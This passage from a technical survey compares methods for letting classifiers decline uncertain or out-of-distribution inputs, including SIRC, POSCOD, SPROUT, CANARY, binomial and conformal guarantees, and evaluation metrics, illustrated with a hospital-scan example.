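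The user can set limits instead of losses. For example, the hospital could require the model to answer at least 70% of familiar scans and at most 20% of outliers, with the lowest possible error rate on the familiar scans it answers. Or the hospital could keep the first limit and cap the share of answered inputs that are outliers. Franc and colleagues prove that the best score has the same form in both cases, with a constant and a threshold that depend on the limits. In the 70% and 20% version, the hospital doesn't need to know how common outliers are.

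They tried those two limits on synthetic data. The conditional risk alone could not meet both. The likelihood ratio alone gave an error rate of 15.7% on the familiar inputs it answered, and the best combination gave 13.3%. Both had an AUROC of 0.88 for telling outliers from familiar inputs, so the usual benchmark would not have shown the improvement.

### SIRC: letting novelty adjust confidence

Before these proofs, Xia and Bouganis (2022), in *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data*, had proposed a formula called SIRC (Softmax Information Retaining Combination) in response to a problem they found with existing novelty scores. On photographs in 200 ImageNet classes, with photographs from the nature collection iNaturalist as outliers, the energy score separated outliers from familiar images better than the maximum softmax probability did.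 It did so by moving the familiar images the model got wrong closer to those it got right, without moving the outliers any further from the latter. The energy score was therefore worse for rejection, since a rejector should decline both wrong answers and outliers.

SIRC therefore ranks inputs mainly by confidence and lets the novelty score intervene when it is extreme:

1. Compute the maximum softmax probability, MSP.
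2. Compute a feature score *S* that tends to be lower for outliers. Xia and Bouganis use either the sum of the features' absolute values or the negative size of the residual, which is the part of the features that the main patterns in the training data don't explain.
3. Measure how many standard deviations *S* lies from its average on familiar data, and call this number *z*. It is negative for inputs that look unfamiliar.
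4. Combine the two into a risk score:

risk score = (1 − MSP) × (1 + *e*^−(*z* + 3))

For an input with an average feature score, the second factor is 1.05, so the result is almost the same as 1 − MSP. The factor is 2 at three standard deviations below average and 21 at six. If the base model is 97% confident on a scan, the risk score is 0.03 when the scan's feature score is average, 0.06 at three standard deviations below average, and 0.63 at six. A scan with an average feature score and 55% confidence has a risk score of 0.47, so it ranks as less risky than the 97%-confidence scan at six standard deviations below average.

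The 3 in the exponent and the unit of one standard deviation are defaults that an engineer can tune on familiar data. Xia and Bouganis preferred this formula to the simpler options of adding or multiplying the scores. Adding them could catch more outliers only by ranking right and wrong answers on familiar inputs less well. With multiplication, adding an arbitrary constant to the feature score would completely change the ranking.

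Their objection to adding a feature score is consistent with the proofs, which are about adding the likelihood ratio. The exponential in SIRC brings the feature score closer to that ratio. If *S* has a normal distribution with the same spread for both sources, and outliers average one standard deviation lower, then *e*^−*z* is proportional to the likelihood ratio. But SIRC multiplies this term by 1 − MSP, while the best rule adds it whatever the risk is. For SIRC to rank an outlier on which the model is 99.99% confident above the ordinary scan with 55% confidence, the outlier's feature score would have to be more than eleven standard deviations below average.

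### POSCOD: learning the ratio from incoming data

The formula from the proofs can do more harm than SIRC if the ratio is badly estimated. Narasimhan and colleagues tested this on ImageNet by replacing the ratio with ordinary feature scores. They measured the area under a risk-coverage curve that counts both wrong answers and answered outliers, so lower is better. With the sum of the features' absolute values, the formula did worse than the maximum softmax probability alone on all eight sets of outliers. On photographs of celebrities' faces, the area rose from 0.241 to 0.337. With the residual score, the formula reduced the area to 0.145 on the faces and improved results on five of the eight sets, but worsened them on the other three. SIRC with the sum of absolute values stayed within 0.012 of the maximum softmax probability's area on every set.

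Franc, Paplham and Prusa (2024), in *SCOD*, instead learn the ratio from unlabelled inputs that arrive while the model is in use. They also prove that no method can reliably learn the best rule from familiar data alone without assumptions about the outliers. Their method, POSCOD, works as follows:

1. Train the base model on labelled familiar data and use 1 − MSP as the estimated risk.
2. Collect unlabelled inputs from the model's actual use, which will be a mixture of familiar inputs and outliers.
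3. Train a second classifier, on the base model's features, to tell the familiar sample from the mixture.
4. Convert its output into a likelihood ratio, correcting for the familiar inputs in the mixture.
5. Add the risk and a constant times the ratio, and set the threshold so that the system answers the desired share of familiar inputs.

The correction in step 4 matters because the mixture used to train the second classifier also contains familiar inputs. Suppose the hospital has 1,000 familiar scans and a mixture of about 500 familiar scans and 500 outliers. A scan that could not be an outlier still has odds of 500 to 1,000, or 0.5, of coming from the mixture. An ordinary logistic classifier can push those odds down to 0. POSCOD adds a learned term that keeps them above a minimum, and it estimates the share of outliers from that term. In this example, odds of 3 correspond to a likelihood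 ratio of (3 − 0.5)/0.5 = 5.

The constant is α*t*/(1 − α), where *t* is the required share of familiar inputs answered and α is the weight on outliers. With α = 0.5 and *t* = 0.9, it is 0.9. The constant doesn't depend on the share of outliers among future inputs.

The table gives results on ImageNet with three kinds of outliers, including SSB-hard, a deliberately difficult set of images from other classes. Each figure is the area under a risk curve, in percent, so lower is better. The risk is half the error rate on the familiar images the model answers plus half the share of outliers it answers. The curve plots this risk against the share of familiar images answered, from none to all.

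| Rejector | SSB-hard | iNaturalist | Textures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 17.47 | 9.35 | 12.15 |
| POSCOD's likelihood ratio alone | 14.25 | 12.70 | 13.19 |
| Softmax probability plus the best of three ordinary novelty scores | 17.40 | 6.76 | 6.95 |
| SIRC with POSCOD's ratio | 14.27 | 8.02 | 10.50 |
| POSCOD | 6.37 | 4.16 | 4.38 |

POSCOD does much better than either of its parts. This is expected, because the ratio alone does not help reject familiar images that the model gets wrong. On SSB-hard, ordinary novelty scores add almost nothing.

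The shape of the formula explains less of the gap between POSCOD and SIRC than it seems to. In a related test, with a ratio learned from pure outliers, SIRC scored 13.24% on SSB-hard with its default settings and 6.59% when Franc and colleagues tuned them on the test data. The additive rule scored 6.10% and 5.88% respectively. Nobody could tune on test data in practice, so the additive rule's main advantage is that it works well without tuning. The shape mattered more on textures, where even tuned SIRC scored 7.45%, compared with 4.23% for the additive rule.

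POSCOD may not recognize kinds of outliers it wasn't trained on, which is the main weakness of training on known outliers. Its mixture contained the same kind of outliers as the test, though not the same images. Narasimhan and colleagues found this weakness in a similar method on CIFAR-100. Their method had the best result on five of seven test sets when the training mixture and the test had the same kind of outliers, but in only three of ten comparisons when the kinds differed. Versions that used only familiar data did best in the other seven. The mismatched mixtures contained more outliers (90% against 10%), so a shortage of examples doesn't explain the drop.

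### SPROUT: training a model on many measures

A trained combination learns from examples how much weight to give each score, without a hand-written formula. It can also learn rules that no weighted sum can express, including the either-or rule. *Design, framework and benchmark of safety monitors for black-box classifiers* (Khokhar, Zoppi and colleagues, 2026) presents SPROUT, which computes several uncertainty measures for each of the base model's answers and passes them to a small model, built from decision trees, that accepts or rejects the answer.

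Only two of SPROUT's nine types of measure are novelty scores, meaning that they assess the input without using any classifier's prediction. One counts how many of the input's features lie outside their usual range, and the other is an autoencoder's reconstruction error. Two more use the base model's class probabilities, and four check the base model against other classifiers. The last one finds the nearest training examples and checks whether the base model gives them the same label as the new input. It uses distances but isn't a novelty score, because a very unusual input still gets a reassuring result if the base model gives its nearest neighbours, however far away, the same label.

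For tables of data, such as network traffic or sensor readings, Khokhar and colleagues ran nine classifiers on 26 datasets. They recorded the measures for each answer and whether the answer was wrong, which gave more than 13 million rows for training the final model. Because this model receives only the measures, it can work on a new dataset with different columns, but computing the measures still requires training data from that dataset.

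On one network-traffic dataset left out of that training, a logistic regression misclassified 22.63% of inputs. SPROUT rejected 22.64% of inputs, including every error, so it had almost no false rejections. This is less impressive if the second opinions came from much better classifiers, because it would then be simpler to use one of those as the base model. Results on images varied. One network's errors on food photographs fell from 16.69% to 3.28% of all inputs, but SPROUT removed only a small share of the errors on flowers and facial expressions. SPROUT also made classification four to five times slower.

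The novelty scores had little influence on the decisions. The table shows how much each group of measures contributed to the final model, by the model's own importance measure.

| SPROUT version | Novelty scores | Second opinions |
|---|---|---|
| Tables, base model trained with labels | 5% | 88% |
| Tables, base model trained without labels | 18% | 64% |
| Images | 9% | 59% |

This may reflect the training data more than the value of novelty detection. Khokhar and colleagues split each dataset into training and test sets for the base model, so both sets came from the same source and a novelty score had few real outliers to catch. The range check is also very weak because it sets the usual range at 0.9 standard deviations on either side of the average. If a feature follows a bell curve, about 37% of familiar values fall outside that range.

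A hospital that wants a trained combination to use novelty therefore has to include outliers in its training examples. The share of outliers in those examples then acts like *q* in the formula. If half the training examples are outliers but only 10% of incoming scans are, the trained combination will decline too many unfamiliar scans.

### CANARY: what features add to confidence

Even with suitable training data, a novelty score may contain little information that the base model's confidence doesn't already reflect. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* tests this for feature-based scores by combining three choices in different ways: how the score represents the features, how it measures distance, and whether it compares an input with all training examples or only with those of the predicted class. Comparing the combinations shows how much each choice matters.

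Comparing an input only with its predicted class mattered most when the score was used alone. On one network, this choice changed AUROC by 5.6 points, while the choice of representation changed it by 2.1 and the choice of distance by 1.5. Once the score was combined with the maximum softmax probability, the advantage shrank to about 0.2 points on every network. The paper calls this conditional redundancy, since the softmax confidence already reflects most of what separates the classes.

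The only part that remains is how unusual the residual is for the predicted class. On ImageNet-A, a collection of natural photographs that classifiers tend to get wrong, comparing residuals within the predicted class helped on every network. Comparing them with the whole training set helped less, and it hurt on one network.

The paper's detector, CANARY, uses this signal and needs no further training of the base model:

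1. Take the training examples that the base model got right, find the 512 main directions in which their features vary, and remove those directions. On a network with 768 features, this leaves a residual with 256 dimensions.
2. For a new input, measure the distance from its residual to the 100th-closest residual in the predicted class.
3. Convert the distance into *s*ᵣ, the share of correct validation answers with a larger distance. Convert the maximum softmax probability into *s*ₘ in the same way, so that a low value again means an unusual input.
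4. Combine them with a weight *w* chosen on familiar validation data, and decline the inputs with the lowest totals:

total = *w* ln *s*ₘ + (1 − *w*) ln *s*ᵣ

The weight on confidence, *w*, ranged from 0.70 to 0.95 across networks. Suppose *w* is 0.9 and an input's confidence is in the middle of the validation range, so *s*ₘ is 0.5. If its residual is also typical, the total is −0.69. If only 1% of correct answers have a stranger residual, the total is −1.08, which is equivalent to lowering *s*ₘ from 0.5 to about 0.32. If *w* were 0.7, the same residual would be equivalent to lowering *s*ₘ to about 0.09.

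The tests covered five networks and 77 shifts, or 385 cases. Most shifts used digitally corrupted ImageNet photographs, and the others used ImageNet-A and a set of drawings and other renditions. The main measure was the area under the risk-coverage curve in excess of that for a perfect ranking. By this measure, CANARY matched or improved on the maximum softmax probability in 382 cases and was only slightly worse in the other three. SIRC with the residual score did so in 289 cases, and its AUROC was up to 0.039 lower than that of the maximum softmax probability.

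CANARY's gains are also small. The excess area fell from 0.0875 to 0.0780 on the network with the weakest confidence ranking, and only from 0.0582 to 0.0578 on the one with the strongest. In general, the better the softmax confidence ranked the answers, the less the residual added. A comparison of two versions of the same network supports this. AUROC rose by an average of 0.42 points for the version with the weaker ranking and 0.08 points for the other.

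### How CANARY fits with the best rule

The proofs require a novelty term whenever there are outliers, while CANARY's experiments suggest that most novelty scores add very little. Both can be true, because the proofs are about the exact likelihood ratio and the experiments are about substitutes for it. In the extreme case where a novelty score is simply *k* times the estimated risk, adding it gives

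risk + constant × *k* × risk = (1 + constant × *k*) × risk

which ranks every input exactly as the risk alone does. A score that mostly repeats the softmax confidence comes close to this. On SSB-hard, the best of the ordinary novelty scores lowered the area by only 0.07 points when added to the softmax probability, while the learned ratio lowered it by 11.10.

The shifts also differed. CANARY's test images all belong to ImageNet classes, so the base model could have got any of them right. None are outliers in the sense the proofs use, and the best rejector would need only the true conditional risk on the shifted images. Softmax confidence estimates that risk imperfectly, and the residual corrects part of the error, so it makes sense that the gains are largest where the confidence ranking is weakest. POSCOD's outliers belong to classes the base model doesn't know, so the ratio adds information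 that even a perfect estimate of the risk on familiar images would lack.

CANARY can also miss a confident error if the input looks typical of the wrong class in every respect, and the scar scan may be such a case. SIRC and POSCOD can miss it too, because they estimate the risk as 1 − MSP. With a constant of 0.111 and a likelihood ratio of 0.1, the additive rule gives the scar scan a score of 0.03 + 0.01 = 0.04, and the system answers. The hospital could replace 1 − MSP with the failure predictor's output, which estimates the same conditional risk. The score would then be 0.60 + 0.01 = 0.61, and the system would decline. The failure predictor should be trained only on familiar scans if it is used this way. If its training data include outliers, its output already includes part of the risk they pose, and adding the ratio counts that part twice.

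## How much coverage a given accuracy costs

Every rejector needs a threshold, whichever score it uses. Each threshold gives one coverage and one selective risk, which together make one point on the risk-coverage curve. The most lenient threshold accepts every input, so the curve starts at 100% coverage and the base model's error rate. Stricter thresholds move along the curve towards lower coverage. Improving the curve itself requires a better score or a better base model.

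Suppose a base model gets 100 of 1,000 inputs wrong, and a rejector catches 70% of the errors and falsely rejects 10% of the right answers. The rejector declines 70 errors and 90 right answers, 160 inputs in all. The system answers the other 840 and gets 30 wrong, so coverage is 84% and selective risk is 3.6%. A perfect rejector would reach the same selective risk at 93% coverage, by declining 67 errors and no right answers.

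Rabanser (2025), in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, calls the shortfall from the perfect curve the selective classification gap and traces it to five sources of error. No rejector can close the gap when the data are noisy. If all 100 errors fall among 200 scans so blurred that the model gets only half of them right, even the best rejector has to decline all 200 to catch every error. Rabanser also points out that better-calibrated probabilities don't necessarily help, because calibration alone doesn't fix errors in the ranking. If recalibration changes the scores but not their order, the system declines the same inputs at each level of coverage.

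### The rising price of each avoided error

Avoiding the first errors takes little loss of coverage, but avoiding the last ones takes a very large loss. In *ShiftGuard*, Gogulapati (2026) trained a classifier on CIFAR-10 that got 708 of 10,000 test images wrong. The table ranks the classifier's answers by the entropy of the class probabilities, which gives almost exactly the same order as the maximum softmax probability. The last column is calculated from the error counts.

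| Coverage | Errors among the answers | Images declined per further error avoided |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 708 | – |
| 90% | 281 | 2.3 |
| 80% | 98 | 5.5 |
| 70% | 43 | 18 |
| 50% | 8 | 57 |

The number of inputs declined per error avoided rises as coverage falls, because a good rejector declines the riskiest inputs first. If the model has a probability *r* of being wrong on the next input, avoiding one error means declining 1/*r* inputs like it, on average. Chow's rule with a rejection cost of 0.2 stops when *r* falls to 0.2, which is five declined inputs per error avoided. On this curve, that point is probably between 90% and 80% coverage. The overall average can hide this rise. Going from full coverage to 80% means declining 3.3 images per error avoided, but the figure for the second thousand declined is 5.5.

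A more accurate base model also makes its remaining errors dearer to catch. The number of false rejections per error caught is

(share of right answers declined × accuracy) / (share of errors caught × error rate)

For the model with 100 errors, this ratio is (0.1 × 0.9) / (0.7 × 0.1), or about 1.3 right answers rejected for each error caught. If a better model makes 20 errors and the rejector keeps the same two rates, it catches 14 errors and rejects 98 right answers, or seven for each error caught. Selective risk falls to 0.7%, but a radiologist who reviews the declined scans will find that the model was right on seven in eight of them.

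### Weighing rejections against undetected errors

The consequences of a rejection depend on how the rest of the system responds. Khokhar, Zoppi and colleagues, in *Fail-Controlled Classifiers* (2025), design rejectors as parts of a larger system that has to handle each rejection. A car can safely reject an uncertain reading of a traffic sign if it then recognizes the sign early enough. Railway systems already treat repeated silence from a component as a fault, so rejections can lead to a safe stop. An aircraft can't stop in flight, so it needs another way to keep operating.

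The two measures are the share of the base model's errors that the rejector catches, which is 70% in the 1,000-input example, and the share of rejected inputs that the base model got wrong, which is 44%. If a wrong answer has a loss of 1 and a rejection has a loss of *c*, the rejector avoids a loss of 70 and adds a loss of 160*c*. It therefore reduces the total loss only if *c* is below 0.44, which is the same value as the second measure.

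The following results come from two of the paper's datasets, whose test data included types of attack or failure missing from the training data. "Both checks" means that the rejector declines any input that fails either a check on the input itself or a confidence threshold of 0.8.

| Data and base model | Rejector | Errors before | Errors after | Inputs declined | Rejections that were errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
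| Network attacks, random forest | Both checks | 12.3% | 2.5% | 22.3% | 43.9% |
| Network attacks, logistic regression | Confidence only | 24.5% | 1.7% | 62.1% | 36.7% |
| Control-system failures, random forest | Both checks | 12.6% | Almost 0 | 12.6% | 99.2% |

The errors in this table are shares of all inputs, including declined ones. By that measure, the logistic regression makes fewer errors than the random forest on the network data, 1.7% against 2.5%. But it answers only 37.9% of inputs, so its selective risk is higher, at 4.5% against 3.2%.

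The same threshold can also have very different effects on different models. A confidence threshold of 0.8 made the logistic regression decline 62.1% of the network data, but on its own it made the random forest decline only 0.1%. Hardly any of the forest's errors had a confidence below 0.8.

A system can recover coverage by passing a rejected input to another classifier. Khokhar and colleagues tried this with several classifiers in sequence. When the last one was a decision tree that always reported full confidence, the system rejected nothing but missed more errors. Voting among several rejectors left the fewest errors undetected but rejected more inputs.

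### A threshold with a guarantee

A hospital that wants at most 5% of answers to be wrong could adjust the threshold until the error rate on a set of labelled scans, called a calibration set, is 5%. But the number of errors in that set depends partly on luck, so the true error rate could easily be above 5%.

In 2017, Geifman and El-Yaniv proposed choosing the threshold with a binomial bound. A threshold accepts *m* calibration scans, of which *k* are wrong. The bound *U* is the error rate at which *k* or fewer errors would occur with only a small probability δ:

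P(*k* or fewer errors in *m* answers, if the error rate is *U*) = δ

If *k* is 0, this becomes (1 − *U*)^*m* = δ. With δ = 0.05, it takes 59 accepted scans with no errors to show with 95% confidence that a threshold's error rate is below 5%.

That works for one threshold chosen in advance. Someone who tries many thresholds and keeps the best one is more likely to pick one that passed by luck. A simple correction is to divide δ by the number of thresholds tried. Gogulapati compared 315 rules, which were combinations of five scores, 21 thresholds per score and three calibration set sizes, so each rule had a δ of 0.05/315, or about 0.00016. Certifying a 5% error rate then requires 171 accepted images with no errors, or 220 with one error.

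With 95% probability over the choice of calibration images, every rule's true error rate is then at or below its bound. As with conformal prediction, the guarantee holds only on average over many inputs, not within each small group.

### Confidence against feature distance

Gogulapati used these bounds to test whether it helps to measure the distance from an image's features to the average features of correctly classified images in the predicted class, after putting every feature on the same scale. Two of the five scores were logistic regressions that combined several signals. The last three columns give the coverage on test images that could be certified using each score with an error target of 5%.

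| Score | AUROC | Errors in the 5,000 most trusted answers | 250 calibration images | 500 images | 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.923 | 8 | 70.8% | 80.4% | 84.8% |
| Entropy | 0.923 | 8 | 70.8% | 80.6% | 84.8% |
| Both of these | 0.924 | 8 | 70.8% | 80.6% | 84.8% |
| Distance | 0.822 | 48 | None | None | 62.0% |
| All three | 0.881 | 34 | None | 67.7% | 80.6% |

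To be certified with 250 calibration images, a rule has to accept at least 171 of them (about 68%) with no errors. At 70% coverage, the test error rate is 2.2% with the distance score, so about four errors would be normal among 175 accepted images. With entropy the rate is 0.6%, or about one error, so a run with none is quite possible. A poor ranking matters more when labels are scarce, because even a few errors among the accepted images can prevent certification.

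The bounds are conservative. The threshold chosen for entropy accepted 846 of the 1,000 calibration images, and the model got 15 of those wrong (1.8%). The upper bound on the error rate was 4.0%, but the rate on accepted test images was 2.05%. With a target error rate of 10%, the rule still rejected 6% of test images, even though accepting all of them would have given an error rate of 7.08%.

Adding the distance made the combined score surprisingly worse. Gogulapati suggests, but did not test, that this is partly because of how the logistic regression combines the signals. Most images have a confidence close to 1, and the tiny differences among them still help to rank the answers, but a distance term of ordinary size can outweigh them. The counts fit this explanation, since the combined score let through 34 errors instead of 8 at 50% coverage, but 286 instead of 281 at 90%. CANARY may avoid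 the problem because it converts both signals to shares of the validation answers before combining them, though it also uses a different distance.

This result comes from one training run on one dataset, with a simple distance and only 76 errors for fitting the combined scores. The test also included no unfamiliar images, so the best rule for combining the two scores would give novelty no weight here. The result is good evidence against adding this distance to a classifier that receives only familiar data.

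### Conformal prediction with rejection

The conformal method described earlier keeps the labels with p-values above a cut-off ε and answers only if it keeps exactly one. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues derive the error rate of those answers. Over all inputs, the method leaves out the right label with probability ε. It always leaves it out when it keeps no label and never does when it keeps both, so the remaining errors must be among the answers:

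selective risk = (ε − share with no label) / share with one label

With ε = 0.05 and 1,000 scans, about 50 sets should lack the right label. If 20 sets are empty, 230 have both labels and 750 have one, then the empty sets account for 20 of those errors and the other 30 are among the 750 scans the model answers. Selective risk is about 4% and coverage is 75%. The hospital can estimate both figures by counting the sets of each size, before anyone labels the new scans. The risk estimate gets noisy when ε is large and few sets have exactly one label.

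Raising ε increases coverage only up to a point. At first, prediction sets with two labels lose one and become answers, but later, sets with one label lose it and become rejections. On a dataset of 1,055 examples, a nearest-neighbour conformal predictor could answer at most about 40% of inputs. Two values of ε can give the same coverage, and the smaller one then gives fewer errors.

The formula is exact only if the true label arrives after each prediction and the method uses it for the next one. A hospital would usually calibrate once and then process many scans. For a calibration set of *h* scans, it can run the method with a smaller cut-off:

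ε̃ = ε − √(ln(1/δ) / (2*h*))

Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the share of sets without the right label is at most ε. With 500 scans and δ = 0.05, the correction is 0.055, so a target of ε = 0.05 is impossible. With 5,000 scans it is 0.017, and the hospital can use a cut-off of 0.033. The selective risk is then at most the expression above with the original ε. The paper prints ε̃ in that bound, which would make the bound stricter, but its derivation supports only ε.

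Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues also describe calibrating each group of inputs separately, such as men and women or different age groups. If the hospital can recognize scans with scars, it could calibrate those separately and get an error rate for them, but 20 labelled scans of that kind would be too few.

Both methods assume that future inputs come from the same source as the calibration data. The binomial bound requires independent draws from one population, while conformal prediction requires the slightly weaker condition that every order of the examples is equally likely. A new scanner can break either condition and void the guarantee.

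### Summarizing a curve in one number

Researchers usually compare rejectors by a single number, and the choice of number can change the winner.

AUROC looks only at the order of right and wrong answers. It ignores how many errors the base model makes, so it can favour a worse system. The area under the risk-coverage curve averages the selective risk over every level of coverage. If *R*ₖ is the error rate among the *k* most trusted of *N* answers, then:

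area = (1/*N*) Σ *R*ₖ

A smaller area is better. Confident errors increase it most, because an error ranked first counts towards every *R*ₖ, and the early *R*ₖ have small denominators. Among 1,000 answers, an error ranked first adds about eleven times as much to the area as one ranked 500th.

Even a perfect ranking has some area, because the system eventually has to accept the errors. For an error rate *p* and a large test set, that minimum is

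*p* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *p*)

The excess area subtracts this minimum, leaving only the part caused by imperfect ranking. In Gogulapati's test, the minimum was 0.0026, and the area was 0.0136 for the three combined signals and 0.0086 for entropy. The combination was therefore 58% worse by total area and 83% worse by excess area. Subtracting the minimum never changes the order of two rejectors on the same base model, but it can change which of two base models looks better.

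In 2024, Traub and co-authors proposed a generalized version that counts undetected errors as a share of all inputs, as Khokhar and colleagues do, instead of a share of answered ones. An error in first place then counts only twice as much as one in the middle. For accuracy *a* and a large test set, the area under this curve works out as

(1 − AUROC) × *a*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *a*)²/2

For a fixed base model, this metric therefore ranks rejectors exactly as AUROC does. When base models differ, higher accuracy also improves the score, and lower scores are better. A model with 90% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.90 scores 0.014, while one with 98% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.80 scores 0.004, which is much better despite the weaker ranking.

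The measures can disagree about which rejector is better, even with the same base model. In an invented example, two rejectors rank the same ten answers from most to least trusted, and three of the answers are wrong. Rejector A puts the wrong answers in places 1, 9 and 10, and rejector B puts them in places 5, 6 and 8.

| | Rejector A | Rejector B |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC (higher is better) | 0.67 | 0.62 |
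| Area under the risk-coverage curve (lower is better) | 0.32 | 0.18 |
| Generalized area (lower is better) | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| Errors if the system answers 4 inputs | 1 | 0 |
| Errors if the system answers 8 inputs | 1 | 3 |

A is the better choice for a hospital that needs predictions for 80% of its scans, and B is better for one that needs them for only 40%. An average over all coverages can't show which is better at a particular coverage, so it helps to compare the curves at the coverage the hospital expects to use.

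### When AUROC and OSCR give opposite rankings

The disagreements can be worse when some inputs are outliers. AUROC then often measures how well a score separates outliers from familiar inputs, rather than wrong answers from right ones. Another common measure, OSCR, is the area under the curve of accuracy on accepted familiar inputs against the share of outliers accepted.

Franc and colleagues found that these two measures rank three methods in opposite orders on the synthetic data mentioned earlier. Each input is a single number. The familiar inputs form three bell curves, one for each class, centred at −1, 1 and 3. The outliers make up a quarter of all inputs and form a narrow bell curve centred at 3. The methods all use the same ideal classifier, with the exact conditional risk and likelihood ratio, and differ only in how they combine the risk and the ratio.

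| Method | AUROC | OSCR | Error rate on accepted familiar inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood ratio only | 0.88 | 0.82 | 15.7% |
| Risk + 0.2 × ratio | 0.86 | 0.83 | 14.3% |
| Risk only | 0.76 | 0.86 | Cannot meet the limits |

In the last column, methods must again accept at least 70% of familiar inputs and at most 20% of outliers. The method with the best OSCR can't meet these limits. The outliers lie in the middle of the third class, where the classifier has only about a 9% risk of error on familiar inputs, so they look safe by conditional risk alone. The method with the best AUROC meets the limits but has a higher error rate than the mixture, which has neither the best OSCR nor the best AUROC.

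The same conflict occurs with real images. When the familiar data were handwritten digits and the outliers were CIFAR-10 photographs, the novelty score ViM had the highest OSCR (0.995) and the lowest AUROC (0.860) of the six single scores. Franc and colleagues therefore recommend setting both limits first, then comparing error rates or reporting that a method can't meet the limits. But this requires choosing limits that are achievable and suit the application, and a different choice could change which method ranks best.

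### What the large comparisons found

Before Jaeger et al.'s *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2023), researchers mostly tested confidence scores, failure predictors and novelty scores separately. The paper compared all three on how well they detected the base model's failures. The maximum softmax probability did best overall, even though many papers had reported improvements on it under narrower tests.

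That baseline has mostly remained hard to beat. Gogulapati's review finds that simple confidence scores still do well in large comparisons when the base model is well trained, though the best choice depends on the classifier and the signal. CANARY's small gains fit this pattern, while POSCOD's much larger gains came on inputs from classes the base model wasn't trained on.

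## What rejection can and cannot do under distribution shift

In the earlier example, the base model gets 100 of 1,000 inputs wrong, and the rejector catches 70% of the errors and falsely rejects 10% of the right answers. The system answers 84% of inputs, with a selective risk of 3.6%. If the data change and nobody adjusts the threshold, the base model might get 300 of 1,000 inputs wrong, while the rejector catches only half of those errors and falsely rejects 30% of the right answers. The rejector then declines 150 errors and 210 right answers. The system answers the other 640 inputs and gets 150 of them wrong, so coverage falls to 64% and selective risk rises to 23.4%.

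The base model now makes more errors, the score separates them from correct answers less well, and the old threshold falls at a different point in the new score distribution. To separate these causes, suppose the scores of right and wrong answers follow normal distributions with equal variance. The old rates then imply an AUROC of 0.90, and the new ones imply 0.64.

| Situation | Errors caught | Right answers rejected | Coverage | Selective risk |
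|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old data, 100 errors | 70% | 10% | 84% | 3.6% |
| 300 errors, nothing else changed | 70% | 10% | 72% | 12.5% |
| 300 errors, old ranking, stricter threshold | 90% | 30% | 52% | 5.8% |
| 300 errors, worse ranking, stricter threshold | 50% | 30% | 64% | 23.4% |
| 300 errors, worse ranking, threshold reset | 22% | 10% | 86% | 27.0% |

More errors alone raise selective risk to 12.5%, even though the rejector works as well as before. With the old ranking, a threshold that rejects 30% of correct answers would catch 90% of the errors and leave a risk of 5.8%. The worse ranking therefore causes most of the increase in risk here, and moving the threshold can't undo it. To get back to 3.6% with the new ranking, the system would have to reject all but about one input in 100,000.

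The threshold can also become too lenient. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) tested classifiers built on 16 pre-trained image encoders, adding simulated cloud and other damage to satellite images. Under the heaviest cloud, mean accuracy fell to 15% while coverage stayed close to 100%, so a rejector based on confidence accepted almost every image. The models remained overconfident, and Lehmann and colleagues conclude that rejecting low-confidence answers can't prevent errors a model makes confidently.

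Recalibration and ensembles did not solve this. A Gaussian-process classifier, which is designed to make less confident predictions far from its training data, roughly halved the calibration error under severe cloud but tripled it on clean images. When images were damaged, the features of encoders pre-trained on satellite images moved less than those of encoders trained on ordinary photographs, but lost just as much of the information needed for the task. A novelty score based on distances between those features would therefore probably change little on images the model can no longer classify.

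### What a new threshold can fix

If only the mix of inputs has changed, a hospital can estimate the new error rate from old labels by weighting each calibration example by the ratio of the new input density to the old one. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026) describes this method in a study of thresholds for LiDAR object detection.

Suppose the calibration set has 900 sharp scans with a 2% error rate and 100 blurred scans with a 20% error rate, or 3.8% overall. If half of the scans now arriving are blurred, each sharp scan gets a weight of 0.5/0.9 = 0.56 and each blurred one gets 0.5/0.1 = 5. The weighted error rate is 11%, so the hospital knows to set a stricter threshold before anyone labels a new scan. This estimate is noisier, because the 1,000 weighted scans are only about as informative as 360 equally weighted ones. Reweighting also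 cannot correct for a scanner that supplied none of the calibration scans.

Reweighting also assumes that the right answer for a given input stays the same. If new medical guidelines reclassify a small nodule from "harmless" to "suspicious", the scans do not change, so neither do the base model's confidence, the novelty score or the failure predictor's output. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026), a paper on detecting harmful shifts in models for tabular data, lists this kind of change as undetectable without labels from the new data.

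Fresh labels solve that problem, but the number required can be large. Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Available Guardrails*, calculate how many accepted examples it takes to have an 80% chance of certifying a selective risk below 10%. A single group of inputs with a true risk of 5% requires 179. Certifying 50 groups together requires 450 per group at the same true risk, and 13,407 per group if the true risk is 9%. For a single group at 9%, a normal approximation gives more than 5,000. A shift often moves the true risk closer to the limit, so the hospital may need far more labels just after a change, when it has very few.

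One way to relabel less often is to run a statistical test for shift and relabel only when it raises an alarm. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) applied three standard tests to eight prediction tasks. All three raised an alarm on every task, including those where the conformal method still worked well. The size of the detected shift correlated at most 0.19 with the drop in how often the prediction sets contained the right label. Eight tasks are too few to measure that correlation precisely, but a hospital can't use an alarm that goes off every time to decide when to relabel.

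### Learning from a different unfamiliar source

A failure predictor might rank errors better on new data if its training included some unfamiliar inputs, even if they came from a different source than the new data. Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020) tested this in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift* with BERT, an early language model. They trained it on SQuAD, a dataset of questions about Wikipedia passages whose answers are stretches of those passages.

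The failure predictor was a random forest with seven inputs: the length of the passage, the length of the answer, and the model's five highest probabilities. It was trained on 1,600 held-out SQuAD questions and 1,600 questions from one outside collection. The test set had equal numbers of questions from SQuAD and from a second outside collection not used in training. The table averages results over all 20 ways of choosing the training and test collections from a set of five.

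| Rejector | Coverage at 80% accuracy | Coverage at 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 48.2% | 21.1% |
| The same, with BERT also trained on the known outside collection | 51.8% | 22.8% |
| Failure predictor trained on SQuAD only | 53.7% | 26.7% |
| Failure predictor trained on SQuAD and the known outside collection | 56.1% | 29.4% |
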